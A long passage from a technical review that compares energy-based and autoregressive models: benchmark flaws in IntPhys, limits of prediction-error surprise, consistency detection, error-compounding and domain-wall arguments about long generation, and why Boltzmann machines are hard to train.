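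The 98% has proved unreliable as a measure of physics. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the impossible clips in IntPhys join the start of one computer-generated video to the end of another. The two videos have slightly different image noise, of one or two grey levels out of 255, so the noise changes at the join. A simple detector of this change, which does not model objects or motion, identified the impossible clip in 99.8% of pairs.

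Villar-Corrales and colleagues repaired the benchmark by copying pixels from one clip to the other wherever the two were almost identical, so that only the physical event differed. They then tested several models that measure surprise by prediction error, including newer versions of V-JEPA and their own audio-visual world model, AVJ-WM. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right.

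| Model | Original IntPhys | Repaired IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise detector | 99.8 | not tested | not tested |
| V-JEPA 2 (size H) | 87.3 | 69.4 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (size G) | 92.4 | 64.6 | 47.2 |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4 | 70.8 | 49.0 |

These models score about 70% on the repaired benchmark, well above chance, so they have learned something about objects. But the near-perfect scores largely measured sensitivity to a flaw in the videos. The flaw doesn't affect GRASP or InfLevel-lab, where V-JEPA's advantage was always modest.

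The last column comes from a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,416 videos with realistic scenery, in which objects pass out of view behind obstacles or because the camera moves. Each scene has four versions. In one example, a ball either changes course or rolls straight on, and a brick either blocks its path or doesn't. Rolling straight on is possible without the brick and impossible with it. A model has to consider the ball's path and the brick together, because neither alone shows whether the event is possible.

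People judged 96% of the main set correctly. In the original tests, V-JEPA 2 reached 57.5% and the best multimodal language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 55.6%, even though Bordes and colleagues chose the most favourable settings for each. In the newer results, every model that uses prediction error scored within the range expected from random guessing. Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite much higher scores for two current multimodal models, 77.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Google's Gemini-4 Argon. Both models judged one video at a time, which is harder than choosing between two.

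The 2025 ranking on this benchmark has reversed. This weakens the view that a model must predict video in an abstract representation space to judge whether an event is physically possible. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, however, because the models differ in many other ways.

### Why prediction error misses violations

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found a reason why prediction error can fail. They simulated a ball falling towards a platform that was either solid or had an opening. The ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is physically possible only if the platform is solid, and falling further is possible only if it has an opening.

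V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped, whether it was over an opening or on a solid platform. The error depended on the motion and not on whether the motion fitted the platform, so it gave the right answer over an opening and the wrong one on a solid platform. Hristov and colleagues also used separate scenes to set a single error threshold for "impossible". Its accuracy on new clips, averaged over possible and impossible ones, was 53.9%, and it flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible.

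The model ranked the two endings in the wrong order because its prediction was closer to the one in which the ball falls through a solid surface. A missing partition function doesn't explain the error. For a given platform, both endings share the same opening frames, so the model compares both with a single prediction, and any normalising term that depends on those frames would cancel.

Edits unrelated to physics also changed the error. In another set of videos, repeating a single frame often produced a higher error than the original clip, although nothing impossible happens in a frozen scene. Shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error.

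An error score averaged over a whole video may also be higher for reasons unrelated to the violation. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible, and compared the error there with the error over the whole prediction. For a small V-JEPA model at an early stage of training on video from infants' head cameras, the two measures disagreed on 28.7% of 150 pairs. Only the whole-video score was right in 19 pairs, and only the error at the violation was right in 24.

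Another model, also trained on head-camera video, scored about 80% on violations of continuous motion when Xu and Cai used the whole prediction, but only 54% when they used just the region containing the violation. Much of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture. A larger V-JEPA model, however, improved from about 68% to 73% on the same task when they used only that region, so a single score for the whole prediction can also hide a local contradiction.

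### Clashes among ordinary parts

Song and colleagues give a text example that closely parallels the lamp room, using three statements: a train arrives at either 8 or 9, it doesn't arrive at 8, and it doesn't arrive at 9. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three.

They trained a small language network, RoBERTa-base, to read a whole set of statements and output an energy that is lower for consistent sets. For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier with two outputs, "consistent" and "inconsistent", and prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step. Each approach either checked every pair of statements separately or read the whole set at once. One collection, Set-LConVQA, contains questions and answers in which some pair always clashes. The other, Set-SNLI, includes sets like the one about the train.

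The scores below are macro-F1, which averages performance on consistent and inconsistent sets and has a maximum of 1. Labelling every set inconsistent would score 0.416. The two trained models learned from both collections.

| Model | Set-LConVQA, pairs | Set-LConVQA, whole set | Set-SNLI, pairs | Set-SNLI, whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.566 | 0.926 | 0.493 | 0.710 |
| Classifier | 0.607 | 0.913 | 0.556 | 0.967 |
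| Energy model | 0.440 | 0.969 | 0.534 | 0.941 |

Reading the whole set helped every model a lot, even on Set-LConVQA, where checking pairs should in principle be enough. The problem with checking pairs is that false alarms accumulate. Ten statements form 45 pairs, so a checker that wrongly flags 5% of pairs would flag about 90% of consistent sets if its mistakes were independent.

Matching sound to video provides a similar test. For IntPhys-X, Villar-Corrales and colleagues made pairs of clips that differ in one respect, such as whether a drumstick strikes two or three times. A model must choose the matching soundtrack for a silent video, or the matching video for a soundtrack. Each video and soundtrack is ordinary on its own, so only the combination can be wrong.

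On the tasks that need no earlier context, their JEP-AV model averaged 65.5% and Gemini-4 Argon 65.3%, where guessing gives 50%. People scored between 84% and 99%. JEP-AV learned to predict representations of sound from video and vice versa, while Gemini-4 Argon is a general-purpose model. These scores are no evidence that either approach has solved the problem.

### Which ingredient produces the gains

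Energy-based detectors usually differ from autoregressive ones in several ways at once. They may output a single score, train on mismatched examples, use context on both sides of each part, or predict representations instead of pixels or words. Any of these differences could explain an advantage in detection.

The single score seems to matter least. In Song and colleagues' experiment, when the energy model and the classifier were trained on both collections, each did better on one. When trained and tested on the same collection, they were almost tied, at 0.987 and 0.985 on Set-LConVQA and 0.981 and 0.973 on Set-SNLI. This is unsurprising because a classifier with two outputs decides by the difference between them, which is a single number for the whole set and therefore an energy in LeCun's broad sense.

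The energy model identified exactly the statements that caused an inconsistency in 92.3% of cases, against 78.4% for the classifier and 73.4% for GPT-4o. Song and colleagues attribute this to its training, which compared sets with different degrees of inconsistency. The model learned, for example, that two contradictory sets combined are more inconsistent than one alone. A version trained only to separate consistent from inconsistent sets classified them less well. The advantage therefore appears to come from the comparisons in training, though an energy is a convenient way to learn from them.

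Training on mismatched examples has a large effect, but it transfers poorly between datasets. An energy model trained only on Set-LConVQA scored 0.432 on Set-SNLI, barely better than labelling everything inconsistent. Further training on 100 Set-SNLI examples raised its score to 0.666. For a model trained on Set-SNLI and tested on Set-LConVQA, 100 examples from the latter raised the score from 0.508 to 0.872. Without extra examples, the classifier transferred just as badly. Both the energy model and the classifier had learned the kinds of mismatch they were shown, and perhaps some traces of how Song and colleagues constructed them, but not consistency in general.

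The energy model transferred somewhat to sets of contradictory answers from GPT-4o about polar bears and similar topics. It judged 68.7% of the sets correctly, while GPT-4o judged 59.9% correctly when asked to check its own answers. The energy model still missed almost half of the inconsistent sets. GPT-4o is now well behind the best language models, so the comparison is weak evidence of how current ones would do.

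None of these experiments isolates the effect of seeing both directions. Garrido and colleagues provide the strongest hint. They varied which parts of a video they hid during training, and found that also hiding the end of every clip, which makes training more like predicting the future, gave slightly worse results on IntPhys than leaving context on both sides. However, they used the flawed version of the benchmark. Direction should matter less for a finished text, because a left-to-right model that produces its judgment at the end has already processed all of it. GPT-4o's score of 0.926 on whole sets in Set-LConVQA shows that this can work without special training.

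The case for predicting representations rested mainly on V-JEPA's lead over VideoMAEv2, and two later comparisons gave conflicting results. Hristov and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 using the internal features of both kinds of model. The classifiers reached 57.9% with V-JEPA 2 and 49.2% with VideoMAE2. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports a similar test that included video diffusion models, which learn to generate video by removing noise. All the models scored between roughly 55% and 68%, and the diffusion models scored about as well as those trained to produce representations. The models in both studies also differ in architecture and training data, so neither result can be attributed to the training objective alone.

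## Whether left-to-right generation loses coherence with length

Two arguments hold that an autoregressive model must lose coherence once its output is long enough. LeCun argues that small errors accumulate token by token. The other argument comes from statistical physics and concerns models that condition on only a fixed number of earlier tokens.

### The error-compounding argument

If every token has the same chance e of being wrong, and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n.

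| Error rate e | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether it describes real language models. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the algebra: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error.

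What counts as an error also matters. The formula fits best when only one answer is correct, as in multiplication. An essay can continue in many acceptable ways, and *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a LessWrong forum post, objects that we want a model's output to make sense, not to match one particular sequence. In the lamp room, either state of the lamp is fine after "night", and only the brightness can break the rule. The relevant e is therefore the chance of a harmful token, which may be much smaller than the chance of an unexpected one.

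### Whether errors are constant and independent

Some tokens are much harder to choose than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) collects evidence that errors concentrate in the 5–10% of tokens where the model makes an important decision.

Concentrating errors in a few tokens makes a long answer more likely to be correct only if it also lowers the average error rate. Suppose only 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer can go wrong. If each goes wrong 1% of the time, the answer is correct with probability 0.61, but only because the average error rate across all 1,000 tokens has fallen from 1% to 0.05%. If the average stays at 1%, each of the 50 must go wrong 20% of the time, and the probability of a correct answer is about 0.00001, which is lower than if the errors were spread evenly over all 1,000 tokens.

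Differences in error rate between whole answers matter more. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of all questions and gets 2% of tokens wrong on the other half. The average error rate is still 1%, but a 1,000-token answer is now correct with probability 0.5 instead of 0.00004, because all the errors fall in half of the answers.

Tests of AI agents suggest that error rates vary in this way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take experts 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed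 every time on another third.

METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had faced the same constant risk of failure per hour on every task, it would have completed even a 90-minute task in all six runs only about 6% of the time. The results are therefore hard to reconcile with a single error rate for all tasks, though they don't show whether errors within one attempt are independent.

Errors can also depend on each other in a way that makes long outputs worse than the formula predicts. *How Focused Are LLMs?* (2025) tested leading language models on tasks that repeat a simple operation many times. If errors were independent, accuracy would fall exponentially with length, but beyond a certain length it fell much faster. The paper attributes this to interference among the tokens the model has already generated.

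### Recovering from mistakes

The assumption that errors are permanent has the largest effect on the result. Miranda instead models generation as a process that is either on track or off track at each token. It goes off track with probability e and returns with probability r. Over a long text, the chance of being on track settles at r / (e + r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, this is 0.91, whether the text has 1,000 tokens or a million.

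Being on track at the end isn't always enough. A writer can correct a slip later in an essay, but a proof with a false line in the middle is invalid until the model finds that line and replaces it.

A verifier makes this possible. For example, the proof checker Lean can accept or reject each step of a formal proof. Suppose a model with e = 0.01 writes a 1,000-token proof in 20 steps of 50 tokens, so each attempt at a step is correct with probability 0.61. If Lean checks every step and the model can try each step up to ten times, the proof succeeds with probability 0.998 and takes about 1,650 tokens on average. If Lean checks only complete proofs, the model needs about 23,000 attempts on average to produce a correct one.

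These figures assume that the verifier makes no mistakes and that each retry is independent of earlier attempts. GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt, which suggests that a retry often repeats the failure.

Miranda concludes that the useful comparison may be between autoregressive models with and without a verifier, rather than between autoregressive and energy-based models. Miranda proposes testing this hypothesis by checking which formula better fits real success rates at different lengths. In another post, Miranda points out that Lean is a hand-built energy function that gives a valid proof an energy of zero and an invalid one an energy of infinity. An autoregressive model can therefore also benefit from having whole steps or proofs checked, provided a reliable check exists.

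### Exposure bias

An autoregressive model is trained on real text, a method called teacher forcing, but generates from its own output. This mismatch, called exposure bias, is a reason to expect more errors after the first one. A model trained only on descriptions of possible rooms has never seen a description continue after "night, lamp off, bright", so its training gives it little guidance on what to write next.

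The effect can be large even when the initial error rate is low. Suppose e is 0.001 and the answer has 100 tokens. If mistakes stay isolated, the answer contains 0.1 wrong tokens on average. If every token after the first mistake is also wrong, it contains about 5 on average.

Exposure bias comes from the training method as well as from the order of generation. Reinforcement learning can reduce this bias because it scores the model's own answers, and so trains the model to continue from its own mistakes.

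### When training learns the wrong thing

Under LeCun's argument, the model may still predict the next token well as long as the text so far is correct. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that for some tasks, teacher forcing doesn't produce such a model.

Their example is a path-finding puzzle. Several arms lead out from a central point, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the links between points, and must write the path from start to goal. Working backwards from the goal is easy because only one link leads into each point. To work forwards, the model has to identify the right arm before it writes the first step.

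Teacher forcing lets the model avoid learning this. When the model is trained to predict the third point on the path, its input already contains the correct second point, so it only has to look up the link that starts there. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, only the first step still requires planning. That single token is a weak training signal for learning to trace a whole path backwards, because an error in any one stage of the procedure makes the prediction no better than a guess.

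Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, on 200,000 puzzles. The models learned the training puzzles perfectly but did no better than chance on new puzzles of the same shape, so with five arms they were right about 20% of the time. A model started on a randomly chosen arm nearly always followed it to the end, whether or not the goal was there. Models trained to write the path in reverse did far better.

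This failure doesn't build up with length. If each of five arms has four points, the model gets the first step wrong 80% of the time and the other three almost never. Its error rate averages 20% per step, which would give a 41% success rate under the compounding formula, but the model succeeds only 20% of the time. With a verifier, the model could try the arms one by one. But ten such choices in a row give almost ten million combinations, too many to try if the verifier can check only the finished answer.

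Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, solved most of these puzzles while keeping the same architecture and next-token prediction. They added training examples in which a later part of the path, enclosed in special markers, appeared before the difficult first step. With two, five and twenty arms, accuracy was 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05 after ordinary training, and 1.00 in all three cases with the added examples. On a puzzle with two longer arms, accuracy stayed near 0.50 when the model wrote the path directly, but reached 0.91 when it first wrote its own intermediate goal.

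The failure therefore depends on how the training data present the problem, and generating one token at a time doesn't make it inevitable. This agrees with Blondel and colleagues' defence of the next-token objective.

It is less clear how often ordinary text causes the same problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a novel that introduces a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. The novelist has to plan the backstory before writing the conflict. They conjecture that a model trained on such novels would learn to write the resolution from the preceding text without learning to plan, and would produce contrived stories. They acknowledge that this is hard to test.

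More computation before a difficult choice can also help. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict several steps ahead internally before producing a token. Accuracy on full-sized Sudoku rose from 12.5% to 35.5%, though most puzzles remained unsolved.

### Compositional depth

Early evidence suggested that the number of dependent steps matters more than the number of tokens. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) tested the language models of the time on problems such as multi-digit multiplication, in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. According to Miranda's summary, performance collapsed with the number of dependent steps rather than the number of tokens.

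Thankaraj and colleagues found a similar decline when models had to write out the steps of an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable points in a network. A conventionally trained model was right 100% of the time at problem size 4, 62% at size 11 and 27% at size 15. Adding later parts of the working to the training examples raised accuracy at size 15 to 48%. Larger problems also require longer answers, so this test doesn't separate the effects of depth and length.

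These results concern particular models and training methods. They don't establish a fixed limit on how many dependent steps an autoregressive model can manage, and later systems have completed much longer tasks.

### What long tasks show

Time horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Each task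 is a single connected piece of work. A typical long task might involve debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

If failures occur at a constant rate, a model with GPT-5's time horizon has a 26% risk of failure per hour, and one with a 16-hour horizon has a risk of about 4%. Yet, as Miranda observes, the architecture hasn't changed in kind, so a high error rate is not inherent in left-to-right generation. According to Miranda, developers have reduced the rate with more and better data, more computation and further training. METR's earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. In the on-track model, these correspond to a lower e and a higher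 r.

The compounding formula predicts that a model with any constant error rate above zero will eventually fail. But without a reason why the error rate must stay above some level, the argument doesn't show that models will fail at any length people need. For an even chance of writing 100,000 tokens without a fatal error, for example, a model needs an error rate of about one in 144,000 per token.

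Time horizons are only indirect evidence about tokens, because they measure how long the work takes people, not how much the AI writes. The exact figures are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a time horizon of 16 hours could be anywhere from about 7 to 37 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that difficulty for AI barely rises as the time a task takes people goes from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was therefore a much bigger advance than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

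Progress has been weaker where work is hard to check. Newsroom America also reports that METR staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with companies' data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times those measured inside Google. These gaps would make sense if recovering from mistakes is important, since a model can't correct a mistake that neither it nor a verifier detects.

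The compounding argument shows that a process with a fixed chance of an irreparable error at each step will eventually fail. The evidence on recovery and on differences between tasks suggests that language models do not work this way.

### The argument from statistical physics

Sacco, Sakthivadivel and Levin (2025), in *Topological constraints on self-organisation in locally interacting systems*, consider an autoregressive model with a fixed window, where each new token depends only on the ω tokens before it. They give each token an energy equal to minus the logarithm of its probability, up to a constant, and add up these energies. Because each term involves only nearby tokens, the text behaves like a row of small magnets that interact only with their neighbours.

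A stored pattern in this system is a sequence with the lowest possible energy. Suppose there are m stored patterns. One might be a story in which a lamp stays on throughout, and another a version in which it stays off. A domain wall is a place where the text switches from one pattern to another. Sacco and colleagues ask whether random variation will produce a domain wall.

Whether left-to-right generation loses coherence with length depends on the free energy, F = E − TS. Here E is the energy, T is the temperature, which sets the amount of randomness, and S is the entropy, the logarithm of the number of ways something can happen. Random variation favours changes that lower F. A change that raises E can still lower F if it can happen in enough ways.

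A domain wall has two effects:

- It raises the energy of the windows that overlap it. There are at most ω of these, and each adds at most some amount E_max, so the total increase is at most ω × E_max, however long the text is.
- It raises the entropy. In a text of L tokens, the wall can be in any of L − 1 gaps and can lead to any of m − 1 other patterns, so the entropy rises by log((m − 1)(L − 1)).

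Together these give the inequality

ΔF ≤ ω × E_max − T × log((m − 1)(L − 1))

The first term on the right stays fixed, while the logarithm grows without limit as the text gets longer. At any temperature above zero, ΔF eventually becomes negative, which makes a switch favourable. Sacco and colleagues conclude that an autoregressive model with a fixed window can't settle into a single stored pattern.

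The result depends on the text being one-dimensional. On a two-dimensional grid, a larger region has a longer boundary, which takes more energy to form, so order can persist at low temperatures.

### How long the text would have to be

Setting the right-hand side of the inequality to zero gives the length beyond which the bound guarantees that a switch is favourable:

L = 1 + exp(ω × E_max / T) / (m − 1)

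With two patterns, a temperature of 1 and an E_max of 1, L is about 149 for a window of 5 tokens. L has 44 digits for a window of 100 tokens and 55,590 digits for a window of 128,000. An E_max of 1 is very low, because it means that the worst token in any context is only about 2.7 times less likely than the best. Even if E_max were only 0.01, L would have 556 digits for the 128,000-token window, which is longer than any text anyone will ever write.

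This doesn't guarantee coherence in shorter texts, because ω × E_max is the most energy that a domain wall could add. A story might drift from one version to another through a single slightly unlikely word. If a domain wall actually adds energy ΔE and there are two patterns, a switch becomes favourable at temperature 1 when (L − 1) × exp(−ΔE) exceeds 1. The factor exp(−ΔE) is roughly the probability of a switch at any one gap, so we should expect about one switch in a text of this length. If that probability is 0.01, the length is about 100 tokens, the same scale as in LeCun's argument. In practice, the physics argument also depends on how low the error rate is.

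Sacco and colleagues say their result explains why current language models can't produce long, coherent text. That claim goes much further than the theorem, which doesn't limit the coherence of text that fits in the window. For longer texts, an agent can bring distant material back into the window by keeping notes or rereading files. Sacco and colleagues themselves suggest that interacting with an environment may help a system stay coherent.

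### Range matters more than the form of the model

Sacco and colleagues prove the theorem for any one-dimensional energy made of local terms, and then apply it to autoregressive models. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on left-to-right generation, and an energy-based model whose terms are equally local has the same limit.

For example, suppose a character's name can be spelled "Ann" or "Anne" at each mention, and the energy rises by 4 whenever a mention differs from the one before. At temperature 1, two consecutive mentions match with probability 0.982. The chance that all mentions match is 0.982^99, or about 0.17, for 100 mentions and about one in 75 million for 1,000. These probabilities follow the same compounding formula, even though the model scores the whole text at once. The spelling also drifts, so the 100th mention matches the first only 51% of the time.

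Now suppose the energy instead compares every mention with the first, at the same penalty of 4. The spelling still slips occasionally, but it no longer drifts. The 100th and 1,000th mentions each match the first with probability 0.982.

An autoregressive model can produce exactly the same two distributions, one by conditioning each spelling on the previous mention and the other by conditioning it on the first. Drift therefore depends on whether distant parts of the text can influence each other, which a transformer allows as long as the earlier mention is still in its context window.

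## Why Boltzmann machines are hard to train

An energy function can detect incoherence only if training has given it suitable weights. Each training step for a Boltzmann machine compares the data with configurations the machine generates. Generating them takes longer as the machine learns, which is the main reason most researchers turned to other models.

### The two-phase gradient

Maximum likelihood training raises log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, averaged over the data. A small increase in the weight w between two units affects both terms:

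- The energy contains −w multiplied by the states of the two units. If both are on in x, −E(x) rises at the same rate as w. Otherwise it doesn't change.
- Z is the sum of exp(−E), and the terms that grow are those for configurations with both units on. The rate at which log Z rises is these terms' share of Z, which is the probability that the machine has both units on.

Subtracting the second effect from the first and averaging over the data gives:

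gradient for w = (how often both units are on in the data) − (how often both are on in the machine's own samples)

The rule for a bias is the same, but with one unit instead of two.

Ackley and colleagues estimated the two terms in separate phases. In the first, they clamped the visible units to a training example and let the hidden units settle. In the second, they let the whole machine run freely. They then changed each weight by a small multiple of the difference between the two estimates.

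Suppose all weights and biases for the lamp room start at zero. The eight configurations are then equally likely, and any two units are on together 25% of the time. In the room's true distribution, "day" and "bright" are on together 39.9% of the time, as are "lamp on" and "bright", while "day" and "lamp on" are on together only 10.9% of the time. The first update therefore raises the weights for the first two pairs and lowers the weight for the third, matching the signs of the weights found earlier (8, 8 and −5).

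The second phase needs samples from the whole distribution, because Z depends on every configuration. Suppose the weights are already right, but the free-running machine gets stuck in "night, lamp off, dark". Its samples never have "lamp on" and "bright" on together, so the estimated gradient for the weight between them is 0.399 instead of zero, and the update makes the model worse.

### Mixing in the lamp room

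The machine produces samples by updating one unit at a time at random, as it does when answering queries. This is called Gibbs sampling, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. The mixing time is the number of updates needed before each configuration appears with the right frequency.

In the lamp room, changing any one variable in "night, lamp off, dark" breaks the brightness rule and adds 4 to the energy. A random update therefore leaves this configuration with probability 1/(1 + exp(4)), or about 0.018, so leaving takes 56 updates on average. Many departures lead straight back, so reaching another possible room takes about 100 updates. Moving between the three possible bright rooms is easy, because changing the time or the lamp adds at most 1 to the energy.

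The table shows what happens when the penalty for breaking the rule is larger. The last column assumes a million updates per second.

| Penalty | Probability of "night, lamp off, bright" | Average updates before leaving "night, lamp off, dark" | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.005 | 56 | 56 microseconds |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 22,000 | 0.02 seconds |
| 20 | 0.0000000006 | 485 million | 8 minutes |
| 40 | about 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 7,500 years |

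A sharper rule makes the incoherent room easier to detect, because its energy is further above the others'. It also slows sampling, because the machine has to pass through an incoherent room to get from one coherent room to another.

Data often form separate clusters, such as pictures of aeroplanes and pictures of dogs, with almost nothing in between. A model that fits the data well puts a high energy barrier between the clusters, and the time needed to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) call this the mixing–expressivity tradeoff in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*.

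*Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) points out that clamped units avoid this problem. If the time and the brightness are fixed, setting the lamp takes one random draw, however large the penalty. Some questions can therefore be answered quickly with a Boltzmann machine even when it can't produce fair samples of whole configurations.

Changing several units at once can also avoid the barrier. For example, turning on the lamp and making the room bright in the same step incurs no energy penalty. However, this requires a way to choose which units to change together, and the number of possible groups doubles with each added unit.

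### Restricted Boltzmann machines

A restricted Boltzmann machine has a layer of visible units and a layer of hidden units, with links only between the layers. Smolensky introduced this design as part of harmony theory. Each unit's probability of being on depends only on the units in the other layer, so the machine can set the whole hidden layer at once, then the whole visible layer, and so on.

Removing the links within layers makes the first phase of training exact. In an unrestricted machine, the hidden units influence each other, so they need time to settle even when the data is clamped. In a restricted machine, one formula gives each hidden unit's probability. It is also easy to sum out the hidden units, which gives an energy for the visible configuration alone. One can then compare two visible configurations exactly without sampling.

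The drawback is that visible units can influence each other only through hidden units, so even a simple rule about two visible units needs a hidden one. The second phase is also still hard. Dabelow and Ueda (2022) note in *Three Learning Stages and Accuracy-Efficiency Tradeoff of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* that the time needed to compute Z grows exponentially with the size of the smaller layer.

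Setting a whole layer at once doesn't remove the barriers either. Suppose one hidden unit links two visible units that should nearly always match, with "both on" and "both off" equally common. Each layer's current state makes the other layer likely to stay as it is, so the hidden unit rarely changes state. If the visible units match 98% of the time, it changes about once in 100 rounds. If they match 99.98% of the time, it changes about once in 10,000.

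Dabelow and Ueda measured this tradeoff on problems including small images and measurements of quantum states. At first, the machine learned how often each visible unit was on, and successive samples stayed nearly independent. Sampling slowed once the machine began to learn how the units depended on each other. In most of their examples, halving the remaining error (KL divergence) roughly quadrupled the samples' correlation time. Later in training, sampling could keep slowing with no gain in accuracy.

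The second stage begins when the error falls below the "total correlation" of the data, which is the average logarithm of Shogenji's coherence measure and is about 0.55 for the lamp room. No model that treats the parts as independent can have an error below this value, so the slowdown begins when the machine starts to learn coherence. Dabelow and Ueda regard this as a limitation of the model itself, not of the training methods, although their case rests on experiments and informal arguments.

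### Contrastive divergence

Geoffrey Hinton's contrastive divergence (2002) shortens the second phase. It starts the machine at a training example, runs a few rounds of updates, often only one, and treats the result as a sample from the model. This works well early in training because the samples drift away from the data toward nearby configurations whose energy is too low.

The method draws biased samples, and the bias disappears only as the number of rounds goes to infinity. With few rounds, the samples stay close to the data. If the machine has a region of low energy far from any training example, the samples never reach it, so training never raises its energy. This is a serious fault in a detector of incoherence, because the missed region may contain impossible configurations.

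Contrastive divergence can also get the relative frequency of two clusters wrong. Suppose 90% of the data are dark rooms and 10% are bright ones, with an energy barrier between them too high to cross in one round. Each run ends in the cluster where it started, so 90% of the samples are also dark. The two phases then cancel, and training stops even if the machine gives dark rooms a probability of only 10%.

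*Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Béreux, Decelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that contrastive divergence produces models that generate poorly when sampled for a long time. Some researchers deliberately train with short sampling runs and generate with equally short ones, which can give good images. But the machine's Boltzmann distribution then differs sharply from the data distribution, so its energies are a poor guide to which configurations are coherent.

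### Persistent chains

Persistent contrastive divergence, which Tijmen Tieleman introduced in 2008, keeps a set of sampling runs going throughout training. After each weight update, the runs continue from where they stopped instead of restarting from the data, so they can reach regions of low energy far from the training examples. If the weights change slowly enough, the runs stay close to the machine's current distribution.

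This relies on the machine mixing quickly relative to how fast its weights change. Béreux and colleagues report that the method often fails on strongly clustered data, because the runs fall behind the changing weights and produce gradients that damage the model.

Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, analysed this failure in a simplified machine whose training equations they could solve for a very large number of variables. Training is guaranteed to reach the correct distribution only if sampling is much faster than learning. With slower sampling, training can settle permanently into a different state. Below a critical sampling rate, the samples can lose all alignment with the main pattern in the data, even though full sampling would preserve that alignment. Tulinski and colleagues found similar effects in standard models.

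Parallel tempering adds copies of the machine at higher temperatures and sometimes swaps configurations between them. At a fifth of the usual β, a penalty of 20 acts like a penalty of 4, so the hot copy leaves the dark room after about 56 updates instead of 485 million. Swaps then carry its configurations down to the copy at normal temperature. The method takes much more computation, since training uses the samples from only one copy. Béreux and colleagues add that it often fails on highly clustered data, where a cluster can vanish suddenly as the temperature rises. Swaps across that temperature rarely succeed unless many copies run at temperatures in between.

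### Why training stalls

Training can fail even when the machine is small. In *Nonlocal Transition Kernel for Efficient Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Sekimoto and Yasuda (2026) produced a failure in a machine with only 10 visible units. These have 1,024 configurations, few enough to calculate every probability exactly. The machine had 100 hidden units and learned from 100 examples, using persistent runs with one round of sampling per update.

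As training went on, the estimated averages moved further from the exact ones, and the probability of the data began to fall. Sekimoto and Yasuda also tracked the second-largest eigenvalue of the sampling process, which shows how long a run continues to depend on its starting point. A value of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 rounds of sampling and a value of 0.9999 to about 10,000. The eigenvalue approached 1 as training began to fail, which suggests that slow sampling was the cause.

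Their remedy stacks smaller machines on top of the one being trained. A configuration can move up the stack, change in the smallest machine, where sampling is easier, and return in a single step. Sekimoto and Yasuda report that this made training more stable and reduced the failures. The method also requires training and running several extra machines.

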